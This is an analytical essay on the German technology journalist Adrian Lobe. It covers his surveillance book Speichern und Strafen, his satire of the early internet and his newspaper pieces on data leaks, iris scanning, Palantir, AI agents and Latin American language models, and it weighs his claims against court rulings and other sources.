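# Adrian Lobe: the career, books and essays of a German journalist writing on technology and society

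## Education, freelance career and prizes

Adrian Lobe is a German freelance journalist who writes about algorithms, data, surveillance and artificial intelligence for German-language newspapers and magazines. He writes regularly for the taz, a left-leaning Berlin daily. He has also published two books with the Munich publisher C.H.Beck. *Speichern und Strafen* (Lobe, 2020) is about surveillance, and the second book, whose English title is *Get off the internet, I need the phone* (Lobe, 2022), is a satirical look back at the early internet. David Burnett translated the introduction to *Speichern und Strafen* into English as *Store and Punish* (Lobe, 2020) for Litrix.de, a site that presents German books to readers abroad.

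Lobe reportedly studied political science and law. The rights pages that advertise his first book (as *Save and Punish*) and his second to foreign publishers don't mention his training, earlier posts or prizes.

Lobe's writing fits his reported studies, as it draws on both law and political theory. In the introduction to *Speichern und Strafen*, he describes a face-recognition check as an arrest that lasts one "juristic second". German lawyers use this phrase, which a writer doesn't pick up from court reporting, for an instant without duration in which, for example, ownership passes through one person's hands on its way to another. He also applies other legal concepts to data, including pre-trial detention, the trial on circumstantial evidence, the presumption of innocence and the certificate of good conduct that German employers ask for. He draws just as heavily on political theory. He applies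 *arcana imperii*, the old term for secrets of state, to what internet companies know about their users, and bases most of the argument on Michel Foucault, the French philosopher who studied how states learned to govern populations by counting them. None of this proves that Lobe has a degree, since many German essayists quote Foucault.

### Writing for the feuilleton

German-language newspapers cover culture and ideas in a section called the feuilleton. Much of it consists of reviews of books, plays and concerts, but it also carries essays on subjects the educated public is debating, often including technology and society.

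A freelancer who writes for several of these sections has no salary and usually no fixed beat. He proposes a subject to an editor, and if the editor accepts it, the paper pays him for the piece. Papers seldom want what a competitor has just printed, so he needs a new angle to sell the same research twice. This arrangement gives him considerable freedom to choose his subjects, but it also tends to make his record at any one paper uneven.

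Lobe's author page at the taz lists twenty pieces, dated from 23 August 2022 to 22 June 2026, though these may be only the latest part of a longer list. Nine are from 2023 and two from 2024. The page lists nothing between 29 March 2024 and 1 April 2025, but as a freelancer he may have been writing for other papers during that time.

Eighteen of the twenty pieces deal with digital technology or the people who own it, on a generous count that includes those about a retouched photograph of the Princess of Wales and a model town that Silicon Valley investors want to build. Of the other two, both from 2023, one is about heat and violence and the other is about the economic conflict between generations. Eleven of the twenty mention AI in the headline or the summary underneath, but none of the three from 2022 does. The last of these, on firms that trade in personal data, appeared on 30 November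 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. Eight weeks later Lobe wrote about AI systems that learn mostly from Western sources.

The taz labels only two of these pieces "Kommentar", the German press's usual mark for opinion, but the rest are hardly neutral. The summary of the piece on smart cities concludes that the fully automated city is not so smart, and the one on iris scans that storing biometric data tends to do harm. Six summaries end with a question, such as whether Ukraine's use of software from the data company Palantir is legally and morally defensible. Editors often write these summaries, so they are better evidence of how the paper presents Lobe than of his own wording, but a paper would not present a news report this way.

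News reporters put the newest fact first, attribute each claim to a source readers could check, and leave out their own opinions. Feuilleton essayists use an event mostly as a starting point for asking what it means. They argue a view under their own names and may cite a philosopher or a novel as readily as an official.

A passage on Boston in the introduction to the first book shows the difference. Lobe writes that the city, under Mayor Martin J. Walsh, introduced a "CityScore", a single number for how well Boston is doing. It combines measures such as the emergency call centre's response time, library use, potholes and traffic jams. A score of 1 is normal, 1.25 is perfect, and anything below 1 is cause for concern. Citizens can look up the day's score on a website, which also shows a trend for stabbings and shootings. All of this could appear in a news report. Lobe then adds that a display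 so much like a stock ticker leads the people in charge to think only in numbers, and that values such as justice decay into mathematical ones. He gives a note for the scoring scale but none for the effect on officials, and he quotes nobody from Boston. A news editor would have asked for at least one person at city hall who had changed a decision because of the score. An essay can present the claim as an interpretation, but the reader has to notice that it is one.

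Marcel Arand (2025), in *Leben in der Datengesellschaft*, a review for a Hamburg student magazine, calls the book's tone factual and sober and praises its concrete examples. One of them is Lobe's sentence that Facebook, with more than two billion users, is in effect a statistics office that runs representative surveys disguised as status updates. The user figure is a fact and the statistics office is a metaphor, a difference readers do not always notice. Status updates are not representative surveys in the technical sense, because the people who choose to post on Facebook are not a sample that mirrors the population. Arand also credits Lobe with avoiding unnecessary jargon but, a page later, finds the text full of technical terms, which is a closer description of the introduction.

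Dagmar Boedicker (2020) explains better what the essay form adds. Boedicker reviewed the book alongside Welf Schröter's collection *Der mitbestimmte Algorithmus* in *FIfF-Kommunikation*, the magazine of a German association of computer professionals concerned with peace and social responsibility. The review tells the magazine's regular readers that some of the facts will not be new to them, but Boedicker considers the book worth their time because Lobe places the facts in a frame of philosophy and democratic theory. Feuilleton essayists often work with facts that specialists already know, and people read their essays for the connections drawn between those facts.

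It also matches how Lobe seems to work. The introduction has twenty-six notes in sixteen pages, and much of what he quotes there comes from written sources: a Google patent application for a home that monitors its residents, an IBM text on "cognitive government", a book by Amazon's former chief scientist, and a good deal of Foucault. A freelancer can do this kind of research from a desk, without a newsroom's travel budget. But a patent shows only what a company wanted to protect, and companies patent many things they never build.

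In a June 2026 commentary for the taz on AI and journalism, Lobe argued that AI is very good at simulating a seemingly objective debate, and that real journalism begins after that, with the courage to be individual.

### What Lobe means by "algorithm"

An algorithm is a fixed procedure that a computer follows to turn data into a result, such as a score, a ranking or a decision. For example, a bank's program takes in a person's income and past debts and produces a credit score, which the bank uses to decide whether to lend.

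Lobe uses the word "algorithm" more loosely. In the introduction, he describes algorithms that determine who counts as ill, creative or creditworthy and that forecast burglaries for the police. He groups them with code that refuses someone entry after scanning their face or deletes a comment. He uses "algorithm", "program code" and "computer" almost interchangeably. But these systems work in very different ways. A city index may be little more than a weighted average, while a face-recognition system compares images using patterns it has extracted from many earlier ones, not rules that someone wrote down. Someone who wants to contest a result needs to know which kind of system produced it.

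Lobe's loose use of "algorithm" suits his interest in a shift of authority. He argues that schools, churches and psychiatric clinics once set the standard for what was normal, but that it now comes from statistics on everybody's behaviour. In his account, the person affected encounters this standard as a refusal on a screen, and he uses "algorithm" as a short name for whatever produces that refusal.

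The short name hides the bank's role. If algorithms decide, then no one in particular has decided, and Lobe draws that conclusion. He writes that the person affected finds nobody to hold responsible and no office that would take an objection. This is a believable description of how it often feels, but it is too strong as a statement about Europe around 2020. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation was already in force, and its Article 22 restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. Boedicker mentions this article in the review of Schröter's collection and adds that national law can make exceptions to the ban. People therefore had some legal protection, though it had gaps. Whether they could use it in practice is a harder question, which a writer familiar with law might have taken up.

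### How he came to the subject

Lobe does not explain in the introduction how he came to write about data. He uses the word "I" there three times, to coin terms for an age of data, a kind of arrest and a kind of society. The account below is therefore an inference from dates and titles.

Lobe was writing about the subject well before the AI boom. Arand dates his first book to 2019, while the sample on Litrix.de gives 2020. The earlier year is more likely, because Boedicker looked up a source for the review on 16 January 2020. Lobe writes in the book that in 2020 China will introduce its social credit system, which rewards and punishes citizens for their conduct, so he finished at least that passage before then. By then he had material for twelve chapters, including one on algorithms that stop travellers at the airport gate and another on search queries that lead the police to a suspect.

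Lobe seems to have come to writing about technology through political theory. He opens the introduction with Sumerian priests who controlled the clay tablets that recorded debts and taxes. He then turns to Foucault's account of the state that counts births, deaths and illnesses in order to govern, and asks who does the counting now. His answer is Google, which he says learns more through its map service than any land registry, including which swimming pools were built without a permit. He spends at most a line on how a face-recognition system or a police forecast reaches its result, which is probably where an engineer turned journalist would have started.

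Lobe's early taz pieces mostly continue the book's themes. In August 2022 he wrote about a Bavarian plan to reward green behaviour with digital tokens, which critics likened to surveillance in China. The book has a chapter on the face as a passport, and in August 2023 the taz published his piece "Das Auge als Ausweis" ("The Eye as an Identity Card"). In April 2025 he returned to the subject of another chapter, what genes reveal, with a piece on the data leak at the ancestry company 23andMe. When AI dominated the news in 2023, he already had questions about who owned the machine and whose data went into it. His turn to AI may also reflect demand, since freelancers write what editors will buy, and in 2023 editors were presumably buying a lot of writing about AI.

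## Two books: the data prison and the early internet

The title *Speichern und Strafen* plays on *Überwachen und Strafen*, the German title of Foucault's *Discipline and Punish*, a history of how prisons, schools and barracks trained people to obey. Lobe sets out nearly the whole theory in the introduction and applies it to particular cases in the later chapters.

### From counting people to calculating norms

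Foucault called governing a population by counting it "governmentality". In Lobe's summary, European governments discovered in the eighteenth century that they were dealing with a population as well as with subjects who obeyed or disobeyed. Seen this way, a town is an open series of carts, passers-by, thieves and arriving ships. No ruler can command such a series, but officials can estimate, though they need statistics to do so, how it will probably continue.

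Lobe then argues that the state is no longer the only one doing this counting, or the best at it. Google can see in real time in which regions people are searching for baby food, LinkedIn knows where firms are hiring, and Apple counts the steps of more than 800 million iPhone users. The Google patent on the monitored home describes a kitchen camera that detects over days or weeks how many people live there, and a "household policy manager" that tracks the children's screen time and the tone family members use with each other. Lobe calls this a dynamic census, carried out household by household, and concludes that the big internet firms have become para-state actors.

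Lobe needs more than finer data to support this conclusion. A statistics office counts everybody so that a government can tax people and build schools for them, whereas Google counts its users mostly to sell advertising and can neither tax nor imprison them. Its knowledge becomes something like state power in particular situations, such as when the police obtain a suspect's search history. Lobe mentions criminal prosecution, but he writes as if holding the data already amounted to ruling people.

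Lobe writes that governments now want to know what individuals will do as well as how many of them there are. He cites British authorities that use data analysis to look for child abuse and US tax officials who use software to predict tax offences. The Belgian legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy calls this "algorithmic governmentality", meaning government by automated analysis of mass data that models, anticipates and influences possible behaviour. Lobe also borrows her remark that such a system governs on the basis of reality instead of governing reality. Older authorities wrote rules and measured people against them, whereas the system Rouvroy describes finds correlations in recorded behaviour and treats each person according to the pattern he or she fits.

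Lobe takes his term for the resulting standard, "computational norm", from the Italian philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli, who describes it as calculated from below. But in the passage Lobe quotes, Pasquinelli says that pattern recognition has replaced institutional norms only "in some cases". Lobe drops this qualification when he claims that algorithms determine who is ill, creative or creditworthy. The claim is plausible for credit, but German employees who want sick pay still need a doctor to confirm that they are ill.

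Lobe's example of government by such figures is Boston's CityScore, in which 1 is normal and anything lower is a concern. If, for example, the city aimed to repair 80 per cent of potholes on time and managed 88 per cent, that measure would score 88/80, or 1.1. At 72 per cent it would score 0.9, and officials should look into why. But officials choose these targets, so CityScore doesn't illustrate the norms that nobody set, which Lobe discusses in his next paragraph.

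### A prison without walls

Finally, people supply the data themselves. Lobe describes smartphones and fitness trackers as electronic ankle tags that people put on voluntarily, and the smart home as house arrest. He calls the result the data prison (*Datengefängnis*), a society in which the data from people's own devices hold them in place. It has no cells or guards, and its inmates are like prisoners on day release whose phones report their position at every step. He casts Alexa, Siri and Cortana as the wardens, since they listen to the inmates, watch their behaviour and track their location.

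Lobe also has a historical explanation for why people accept this. In *Adrian Lobe*, Boedicker (2020) quotes a later passage in which Lobe argues that the counterculture of 1968 dismantled the old apparatus of discipline, and that obedience, which people increasingly understood as self-discipline, then took a new form in the data prison. A few pages later, Lobe writes that people without a mobile signal feel as if they were in solitary confinement.

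Lobe's model for all this is the panopticon, a ring-shaped prison with a watchtower in the middle. Prisoners never know whether the guard is looking, so they behave as if he always were, but this only works if they know about the tower. On the next page, however, Lobe writes that the real threat lies in how unnoticeable the new controls are. People who don't notice a control have no reason to behave well because of it. A secret score that raises the price of a loan changes what people can get without disciplining them, whereas a tracker that reports to a health insurer may discipline its wearer. Rouvroy's account covers the secret score much better than Foucault's prison does. Boedicker does not discuss this difference and writes that all the inmates have internalised the power over them. Arand does not discuss it either, and quotes the panopticon passage with approval.

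Lobe claims in the introduction that every act of storing data is an arrest. He uses the term "micro-arrest" (*Mikro-Festnahme*) for a face-recognition check, in which a system seizes a person's data and examines the data as police would examine a suspect. He says people don't find the check intrusive because it searches only their "data body". As the cameras spread, he argues, the many small arrests will turn into permanent detention.

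Taken literally, this is wrong, because a person under arrest cannot leave, while a traveller whose face a camera has just recorded usually walks on and may never find out. The image fits much better in Lobe's chapter on the airport, where the gate stays shut and the machine does stop a person. Lobe uses the same word whether the gate opens or stays shut, which makes it harder to say why a shut gate is worse. Neither Boedicker nor Arand raises this objection.

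A German court has nevertheless come close to Lobe's view. In December 2018 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that when Bavarian police scan a number plate, they interfere with the driver's basic rights even if the scanner finds no match and deletes the plate at once. That is very nearly an arrest lasting a juristic second. But the right at stake was control over one's personal information, and the judges did not treat the drivers as detained. The distinction matters because German police must bring an arrested suspect before a judge by the end of the next day, whereas the remedy for an unlawful record is to delete it.

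### Predicted crimes and the police patrol

Lobe describes search histories, routes and log-ins as adding up to a criminal record for people whom no court has convicted. From this he derives the pre-crime (*Vorverbrechen*), an offence that exists only as a prediction. Someone can be accused of it merely for having thought of the deed or for showing data points "typical of criminals". In his example, however, software calculates a high risk of burglary for a neighbourhood, and the police send a patrol car there before anything happens. The software assesses a place and accuses nobody who lives there, so the example lacks the accused person in his definition.

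If the police always arrived before the crime, there would be nothing left to punish. Lobe calls this the post-penal society (*Post-Strafgesellschaft*), an order in which technology makes it impossible to break a rule. The sanction is then that nobody can carry out the act. The patrol car is again a weak example because it only makes burglary riskier, so the airport gate fits better.

Boedicker explains that such an order should worry a democrat because technical defaults that make it impossible to break a rule also remove that rule from political debate. A society often notices a problem because many people are breaking a rule. If half the drivers on a road ignore the speed limit, the council may learn that the limit is wrong or the road is badly built. It would not learn this from the drivers if their cars could not exceed the limit.

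Lobe's best argument in the introduction is that officers who patrol a high-risk area and meet no burglar don't know whether they scared one off or whether the forecast was wrong and nobody had planned a burglary. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the software flags 2,000 nights, each for one neighbourhood, and puts the risk of a burglary at 10 per cent a night. Without patrols, the police would expect 200 burglaries. They patrol on every flagged night and count 80.

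The forecast risk of 10 per cent may have been right, with patrols deterring 120 of 200 burglaries, or 60 per cent, or the true risk may have been only 4 per cent, with patrols deterring none. If *p* is the true risk and *d* the share of burglaries that patrols deter, the police observe only the product *p*(1 − *d*). Because 0.10 × 0.4 and 0.04 × 1 both equal 0.04, the police cannot tell which explanation is right, even with data from more nights.

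They could settle it by drawing lots. On half of the flagged nights, chosen at random, the patrol stays away.

| Invented figures | Forecast right, patrols deter 60% | Forecast too high, patrols deter nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Burglaries on 2,000 flagged nights, all with patrols | 80 | 80 |
| Burglaries on 1,000 flagged nights with a patrol | 40 | 40 |
| Burglaries on 1,000 flagged nights without a patrol | 100 | 40 |

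Burglaries on the flagged nights without a patrol show the true risk, and the difference between those nights and the patrolled ones shows how much the patrols deter burglars. Comparing them with a sample of nights that the software did not flag would show whether it picks out dangerous places at all. The police would also have to count burglaries in neighbouring streets, in case the burglars had only moved there.

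The uncertainty is real, but Lobe is too quick to treat it as permanent. He writes that forecasting creates new insecurity, and that the state responds with more prevention and surveillance and turns into a "highly neurotic machine". Police in Shreveport, Louisiana, instead tested forecasting in 2012 by comparing districts that used forecasts with districts that did not. Evaluators from the research organisation RAND found no statistically significant drop in property crime. Lobe could reply that few police chiefs would agree to such a test, because it would be hard to explain to burglary victims why the patrol stayed away on a night when the software gave a warning. The spiral he describes remains quite possible as long as chiefs avoid these tests, though they could choose to run them.

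### Where a person can appeal

Lobe compares a person rejected by a computer to Josef K. in Kafka's novel *The Trial*, whom two guards arrest without naming an authority or a charge, and who has to look for the courtroom himself. Lobe says the old institutions were harsh, but people could push back against them. A pacifist, for example, could refuse military service, and a teacher could resign. He argues that the programmed society no longer has institutions, meaning bodies with transparent procedures and a postal address. In Burnett's English version, he says only that there are "fewer" of them, which is easier to defend. Both versions keep the stronger claim that there is nowhere to lodge an appeal.

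Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, allows fully automated decisions about a person for a contract or with that person's consent. In those cases, the person still has the right to have a human step in, to state their view and to contest the result.

Article 22 had a loophole, however. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, calculates scores and passes them to banks. The agency could say that it only supplied a number and the bank decided, while the bank could say that an employee had decided, even if the employee merely followed the score. After a lender turned a woman down, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how the method worked, but kept the factors and their weights as a business secret. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender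 "draws strongly" on it, so Article 22 applies to the agency too. Until then, Lobe's picture of a refusal for which nobody is answerable had been fairly accurate for many borrowers, but the ruling shows that a court could change this.

Later laws cover other examples Lobe gives. He describes a deleted comment whose author never learns the reason. Since February 2024, the EU's Digital Services Act has required platforms to explain such deletions, and larger platforms to handle complaints about them. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment or to disadvantages in an unrelated part of life. It also bans predicting, from profiling or personality traits alone, that a particular person will commit a crime, which is close to Lobe's definition of pre-crime. The ban generally doesn't cover burglary forecasts for a neighbourhood, so the police may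 still send the patrol car in his example.

One strong reply in Lobe's favour is that a right of appeal helps only people who know that a system has judged them. He writes of people who are put on lists, such as a no-fly list, without a hearing or any notice. Josef K., by contrast, knew that he was under arrest. The GDPR does not cover police work against crime, which falls under a separate directive that allows national laws to limit what people can find out.

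### The later chapters and the forecast about China

After the airport gate, Lobe devotes a chapter to program code that replaces law. In a passage that Boedicker quotes, he borrows from the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben and calls the algorithm a "constitutional dictatorship" that suspends statutes and produces its own norms. Other chapters cover household devices as the crime scene of the future and how a person's genes can expose their relatives. In the chapter on faces, Lobe asks whether people disfigured by disease or a war wound, or who have lost their fingers in an accident at work, would be turned away at a border because a machine can't read them. This question is better than much of the prison imagery because Lobe specifies who would be hurt and how.

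He closes with a chapter on the "post-election society". Boedicker traces a similar phrase, "post-voting society", to a 2017 brochure on smart cities from a German federal institute for building and urban research. The idea is that a state with enough data about what people do and want would have less need to ask them. The brochure described this as a possible future, and no German government has adopted it as policy. A city could perhaps use behavioural data to decide where to run more buses, but people would still need elections to remove those in charge.

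Lobe's most checkable forecast is that China's social credit system, due in 2020, would give citizens grades, like marks at school. The date came from a plan the Chinese government published in 2014, which ran to 2020. China did not introduce a national grade for every citizen that year and still has none. Instead, it built a set of separate schemes. Courts keep blacklists of people who defy judgments, often over debts, and those people cannot buy plane tickets. Regulators rate companies. A few cities tried giving residents points, including Rongcheng on the east coast, where everyone started with 1,000.

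The forecast was therefore wrong in the form Lobe gave it. His wider point was that an authoritarian state can use computers to make good conduct a condition of ordinary life, and the blacklists are decent evidence for that. A debtor who can't book a flight faces something very like the airport gate Lobe described. In a February 2025 review, Arand quotes the forecast to show how topical the book is, without mentioning that its date had passed. Boedicker took a similar line in 2020, writing that only boundless naivety lets Germans think they are far from Chinese conditions.

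### Reviews

Both reviewers liked the book. Boedicker found it both disturbing and entertaining, and recalled an article by Jörg Pohle that proposed an inventory of the places where people still live free from recording and outside control. Arand called the book a wake-up call and credited Lobe with innovative solutions, but named none. Neither reviewer wrote for a newspaper or disputed any of the book's claims. The journal *MEDIENwissenschaft* published a third review, *Adrian Lobe* (Flömer, 2020).

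### The web before the data prison

Lobe turns from theory to comedy in his second book, *Mach das Internet aus, ich muss telefonieren*. It goes back to the Germany of the 1990s and early 2000s, when a modem the size of a chocolate box stood in the living room and parents shouted because nobody could use the phone. The 192-page book has eight chapters, on subjects such as the stock-market fever, the first gadgets and the fear of a great computer crash. The publisher's English description mentions the tennis player Boris Becker advertising AOL, and Chancellor Helmut Kohl fending off journalists who ask about the information superhighway and wondering whether it might be like road building, with something for each federal state.

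A contrast in the publisher's German text connects the book on the early internet to *Speichern und Strafen*, though it is not a sequel. According to the publisher, people in those days could surf without meeting a storm of abuse, leave a message unread without others giving them up for dead, and visit websites without anyone following them.

The last of these is only partly true. In 1994 Netscape built cookies into its software. These small files let a website recognise a returning browser, and by the end of the decade advertising firms such as DoubleClick used them to follow people from one site to the next. Those firms could learn little by later standards, because a family shared one computer, went online for an hour because each minute cost money, and had no internet access when they went out. Most of the data prison depends on the smartphone, which removed these limits.

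Two of the chapter titles suggest that people gave up their privacy voluntarily before the smartphone existed. One describes a trip "by webcam into the TV slammer", apparently a reference to *Big Brother*, the show whose contestants chose to move into a house full of cameras. The last is a joke based on studiVZ, a social network for German students that started in 2005. Members entered their names, their universities and often their courses so that they could "gruscheln" one another, a made-up word for something between greeting and cuddling.

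## Newspaper essays on surveillance and AI since 2022

Members of studiVZ gave away their names and courses, and customers of the ancestry company 23andMe gave away their saliva. In April 2025 Lobe described 23andMe's data leak in the taz as a digital "Super-GAU", a German term for a nuclear accident worse than any the engineers planned for. The taz's short summaries give his conclusions without his evidence, so testing these claims requires mostly other people's work. None of the twenty headlines and summaries on his author page concerns AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), loss of control, superintelligence or AI regulation.

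### Bodies and movements

The hackers got into about 14,000 23andMe accounts without having to break into the company's servers. According to the company, they used "credential stuffing", which the American digital rights group EFF explained at the time as trying out usernames and passwords leaked from another website. From each account, they could also view the profiles of the owner's genetic relatives who had joined a feature for finding each other. They stole the data of 6.9 million customers in total, nearly 500 for every account opened (Brown, 2023, *Hacker stole data of 6.9 million 23andMe customers*). Lobe had devoted a chapter of his first book to how one person's genes expose their relatives, and the hack supported his argument.

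The taz described the case less exactly, as a leak of genetic data. EFF found names, birth years, sex and some ancestry results in the stolen profiles, but no genetic data. 23andMe later admitted that the thieves had also taken raw genetic data from some of the accounts they opened directly, so the description fits a small minority of the victims. For the others, the danger came from the ancestry results, because someone who wants to harass Jews can do it with a list of names. The first lists offered allegedly covered a million users of Ashkenazi Jewish descent and 100,000 of Chinese descent.

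One could object that better security would have prevented the 23andMe breach. John Edwards, the head of Britain's data protection authority, took roughly that view, writing in a letter quoted in heise online's *Gene data* that the company had "failed to put in place basic measures". According to a University of Calgary blog, Britain fined 23andMe £2.3 million, or about £15 for each of the more than 150,000 residents affected.

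23andMe declared bankruptcy in March 2025, a week before Lobe's article, and DW's *23andMe* (2025) raised the question of what would happen to the genetic data of 15 million people. That July, a non-profit led by the company's co-founder Anne Wojcicki bought the business for $305 million and promised to keep the existing privacy rules. Customers could delete their data, but they had no say in who bought the company, and better security would not have changed that. The sale is therefore better evidence for Lobe's concern about who holds the data than the hack is.

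In August 2023 Lobe wrote about the wish of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to scan everybody's irises. Altman co-founded Tools for Humanity, whose spherical camera, the Orb, scans a person's eyes and issues a digital credential called World ID. People can use it to show online that they are human, and they can receive a cryptocurrency in return for the scan. If the iris data leaks, they cannot change their irises as they would a password. Lobe concluded that storing such data does more harm than good.

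Lobe was right to criticise the storage of iris data. A passport gate needs no central collection because it compares a traveller's face only with the photograph in the passport. To ensure that nobody registers twice, Tools for Humanity must compare each new iris with all the earlier ones, so it has to store some data from every eye. As the collection grows, so does the risk of error. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that the irises of two different people match by mistake once in a trillion comparisons. Once a billion people have registered, each newcomer goes through a billion comparisons and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrongly refused. By the time the system reached a billion users, it would have compared about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs of eyes and wrongly flagged some 500,000 honest people as already registered. Lobe described people in this position, facing a refusal on a screen, in his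 first book.

Two weeks before Lobe's article, Fortune (2023) called the Orb project promising once one got past the science fiction, because verifying people's identity online is a very hard problem. Fortune (2025) noted that the problem has since become harder, partly because of OpenAI's own tools. Since 2024 the project has split each iris code into encrypted parts held by different organisations, so that none of them can read the code alone. Lobe could hardly have considered this change in 2023, but it does weaken a blanket verdict on storage. The scan still proves only that a human being registered, and that person can lend the credential to a bot.

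Regulators in Bavaria, Brazil, Kenya, South Korea and Spain have investigated the company, and some of the investigations ended in fines or demands to delete data, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Altman told IAPP's 2025 conference that people need time to get comfortable with new technology. The company went ahead with launches in the United States in April 2025 (Weiss, 2025) and in Britain that June. By November it had reached 2 per cent of its target of a billion users, according to the TechSpot writer midian182 in *Sam Altman's iris-scanning World project wants a billion users*.

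In March 2023 Lobe asked whether Ukraine's use of software from the American data company Palantir to follow Russian troop movements was legally and morally defensible. Tracking troops is fairly easy to defend legally, because soldiers are lawful targets and the laws of war do not forbid an army to find out where the enemy is. The legal case is harder to make when software helps to pick targets, because the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. An officer who has two minutes to approve a location may not be able to check how the software identified it.

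Palantir was also a domestic issue for German readers. Three weeks before the article, the Federal Constitutional Court had ruled that the rules allowing police in Hesse and Hamburg to analyse personal data automatically were unconstitutional. Hesse's police used Palantir's software for this. Such a tool can be harder to defend when police use it to search files that include witnesses and victims than when an invaded country uses it.

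The strongest opposition to Lobe's moral argument comes from Ukraine. *Palantir’s AI Vision Meets Its Strongest Test in Ukraine*, published by the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media, presents the software as helping a democracy fight off a larger army. That is a good argument for using it now, but it doesn't settle what happens to the tools and data afterwards, or how far a wartime exception should go. Bergengruen (2024) raised this second question about Palantir and Clearview, a face-recognition company, in *Tech Companies Turned Ukraine Into an AI War Lab*.

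Palantir's role has since grown well beyond tracking troops. In January 2026, Ukraine and the company launched a platform that uses battlefield data to develop AI against drones, Ticong reported in *Palantir Helps Ukraine Turn Battlefield Data Into Drone Intercepts* (2026). In May, the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, listed deep-strike planning among the joint projects, according to Meduza's *Palantir CEO visits Kyiv* (2026). These projects have brought the metaphor in the headline of Lobe's 2023 article, "Daten als neue Munition" ("Data as the New Ammunition"), close to literal description.

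In November 2025, Lobe published a piece on telepathy as a business model, which asked whether AI would bring the breakthrough after 150 years of research. Something like telepathy had already begun for people with brain implants. In August 2025, researchers at Stanford reported decoding sentences that paralysed volunteers only imagined saying, with up to 74 per cent accuracy. As a safeguard, the decoder stayed off until the volunteer thought of a password.

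### Choice and the shopping agent

"Der berechnete Mensch" ("The Calculated Human"), from February 2023, is Lobe's most philosophical piece in the taz. He names algorithms, ready-made phrases and smart fridges as systems that influence decisions, and asks what remains of autonomy.

Whether someone can notice and refuse an influence matters more than the influence itself, since advertisements and friends influence people too. Lobe's examples differ a great deal in this respect. A fridge that reorders milk takes over a decision few people value, and its owner can see what it ordered. The ready-made phrases are more worrying. In an experiment that Maurice Jakesch and colleagues at Cornell published the same month, some 1,500 people wrote a short text on whether social media is good for society. Some of them were given a writing assistant that the researchers had tilted towards one answer. They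 argued for that answer more often, and their opinions in a later survey had shifted the same way, though most had not noticed the tilt.

Three years later Lobe turned from the fridge to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves. In March 2026 he wrote that they would soon shop and plan trips for people, under the headline "Künstliche Intelligenz macht keine Impulskäufe" ("Artificial Intelligence Doesn't Make Impulse Purchases"). If the headline were true, it would be an argument against his worry of 2023. Someone who tells an agent to buy running shoes for under 100 euros and nothing else has made a considered choice and protected it from temptations at the checkout. Delegating can therefore strengthen a person's autonomy, provided the agent serves the buyer.

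But agents have weaknesses of their own. When Microsoft researchers let AI agents trade in a simulated market in 2025, the buyers strongly tended to accept the first offer they received, so sellers who responded quickly did better than those with better offers. Sellers can exploit this tendency just as well as human impulse buying, and in every agent that runs on the same model.

Lobe also suggested that new social norms could arise when bots interact, and asked whether that would be a good thing. His example was Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. People create the agents with the tool OpenClaw and can give them a kind of personality, as Michigan Public's *Moltbook is the newest social media platform* (2026) explains. Within days, 1.5 million agents had signed up. Marek Kowalkiewicz, a professor of digital economy in Brisbane, sent an agent to the forum, spent $20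 in a few hours and found the conversation "mind-numbingly dull".

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia and two co-authors, 2026) offers better evidence than one professor's impression. It analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments by about 185,000 active agents. As on human forums, activity was very uneven, a few posts drew most of the attention, and interest in a post faded with time. But upvotes, unlike those of humans, grew more slowly than discussions did, roughly as *n* to a power below 1, where *n* is the size of the discussion. With a power of 0.8, for example, a discussion twice as long would have 74 per cent more upvotes.

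None of these regularities is a norm. A norm exists when members of a group expect certain conduct from each other and object when someone departs from it, whereas a few posts can dominate a forum because the software shows popular posts first. People also steered many of the agents, and four accounts wrote about a third of the comments. Lobe's suggestion is a reasonable guess about agents that will one day negotiate hotel bookings, but Moltbook is weak evidence for it.

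Whoever runs a platform will have a large say in its norms. Meta has taken over Moltbook, according to *Moltbook*, an undated page on the German AI site AInauten. In May 2026, Lobe wrote about a last tour of Horizon Worlds, a virtual-reality platform that Meta was about to close, which would also end any customs its visitors had developed there.

### Whose language the models learn

In January 2023, in his first piece on AI after ChatGPT appeared, Lobe praised the systems' texts but objected that they learn mostly from Western sources, and called for more diversity. In October 2025 he wrote about a project that tries to provide it, Latam-GPT, a language model for Latin America led by Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA). Better data had seemed to be the remedy in 2023, but Lobe now also asked about ownership, concerned that the big technology companies threaten the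 region's technological independence. His later position is stronger, since a company in California can also buy or scrape Chilean texts and still decide alone what its model does with them.

CENIA's engineers illustrated the problem by asking ChatGPT for the most recent relevant books from Chile. According to Context's *How Latam-GPT is building culturally relevant AI for the region*, ChatGPT named hardly anything except works by the poet Pablo Neruda, who died in 1973. The answer is telling, but the question was a poor test of cultural knowledge because a chatbot without web search does not know the newest books from any country. Asking for important Chilean novels of the 1990s, and for German ones as a comparison, would have separated outdated knowledge from weak knowledge of Chilean culture.

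To close the gap, more than 30 organisations have contributed material to Latam-GPT, including academic archives, news stories and oral histories that existed only on paper, according to The World's *An AI that speaks the languages of Latin America* (2025). A company collecting text from the web would miss oral histories on paper.

Local data can leave people out too. Kulturaustausch's *When an AI speaks Nahuatl* objects that Latin American data sets are often closed to marginalised perspectives. It gives the example of João Antônio Trindade Bastos, a Black personal trainer who was watching a football match in Brazil in April 2024 when police took him into custody because face-recognition software had confused him with a wanted man. His case involved cameras and not a language model, but it shows why "Latin American" is too coarse a category. A model trained on a large collection of Chilean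 newspapers can still contain little information about people those newspapers rarely covered.

A headline in the taz said the bots would learn Indigenous languages, under the label "decolonisation of AI". Most of that work has yet to be done. Latam-GPT reportedly started with Spanish and Portuguese, which colonisers brought to the region. The Internet Society's *From Rapa Nui to South America* describes CENIA's separate work with Indigenous institutions on tools for languages such as Rapa Nui, the language of Easter Island.

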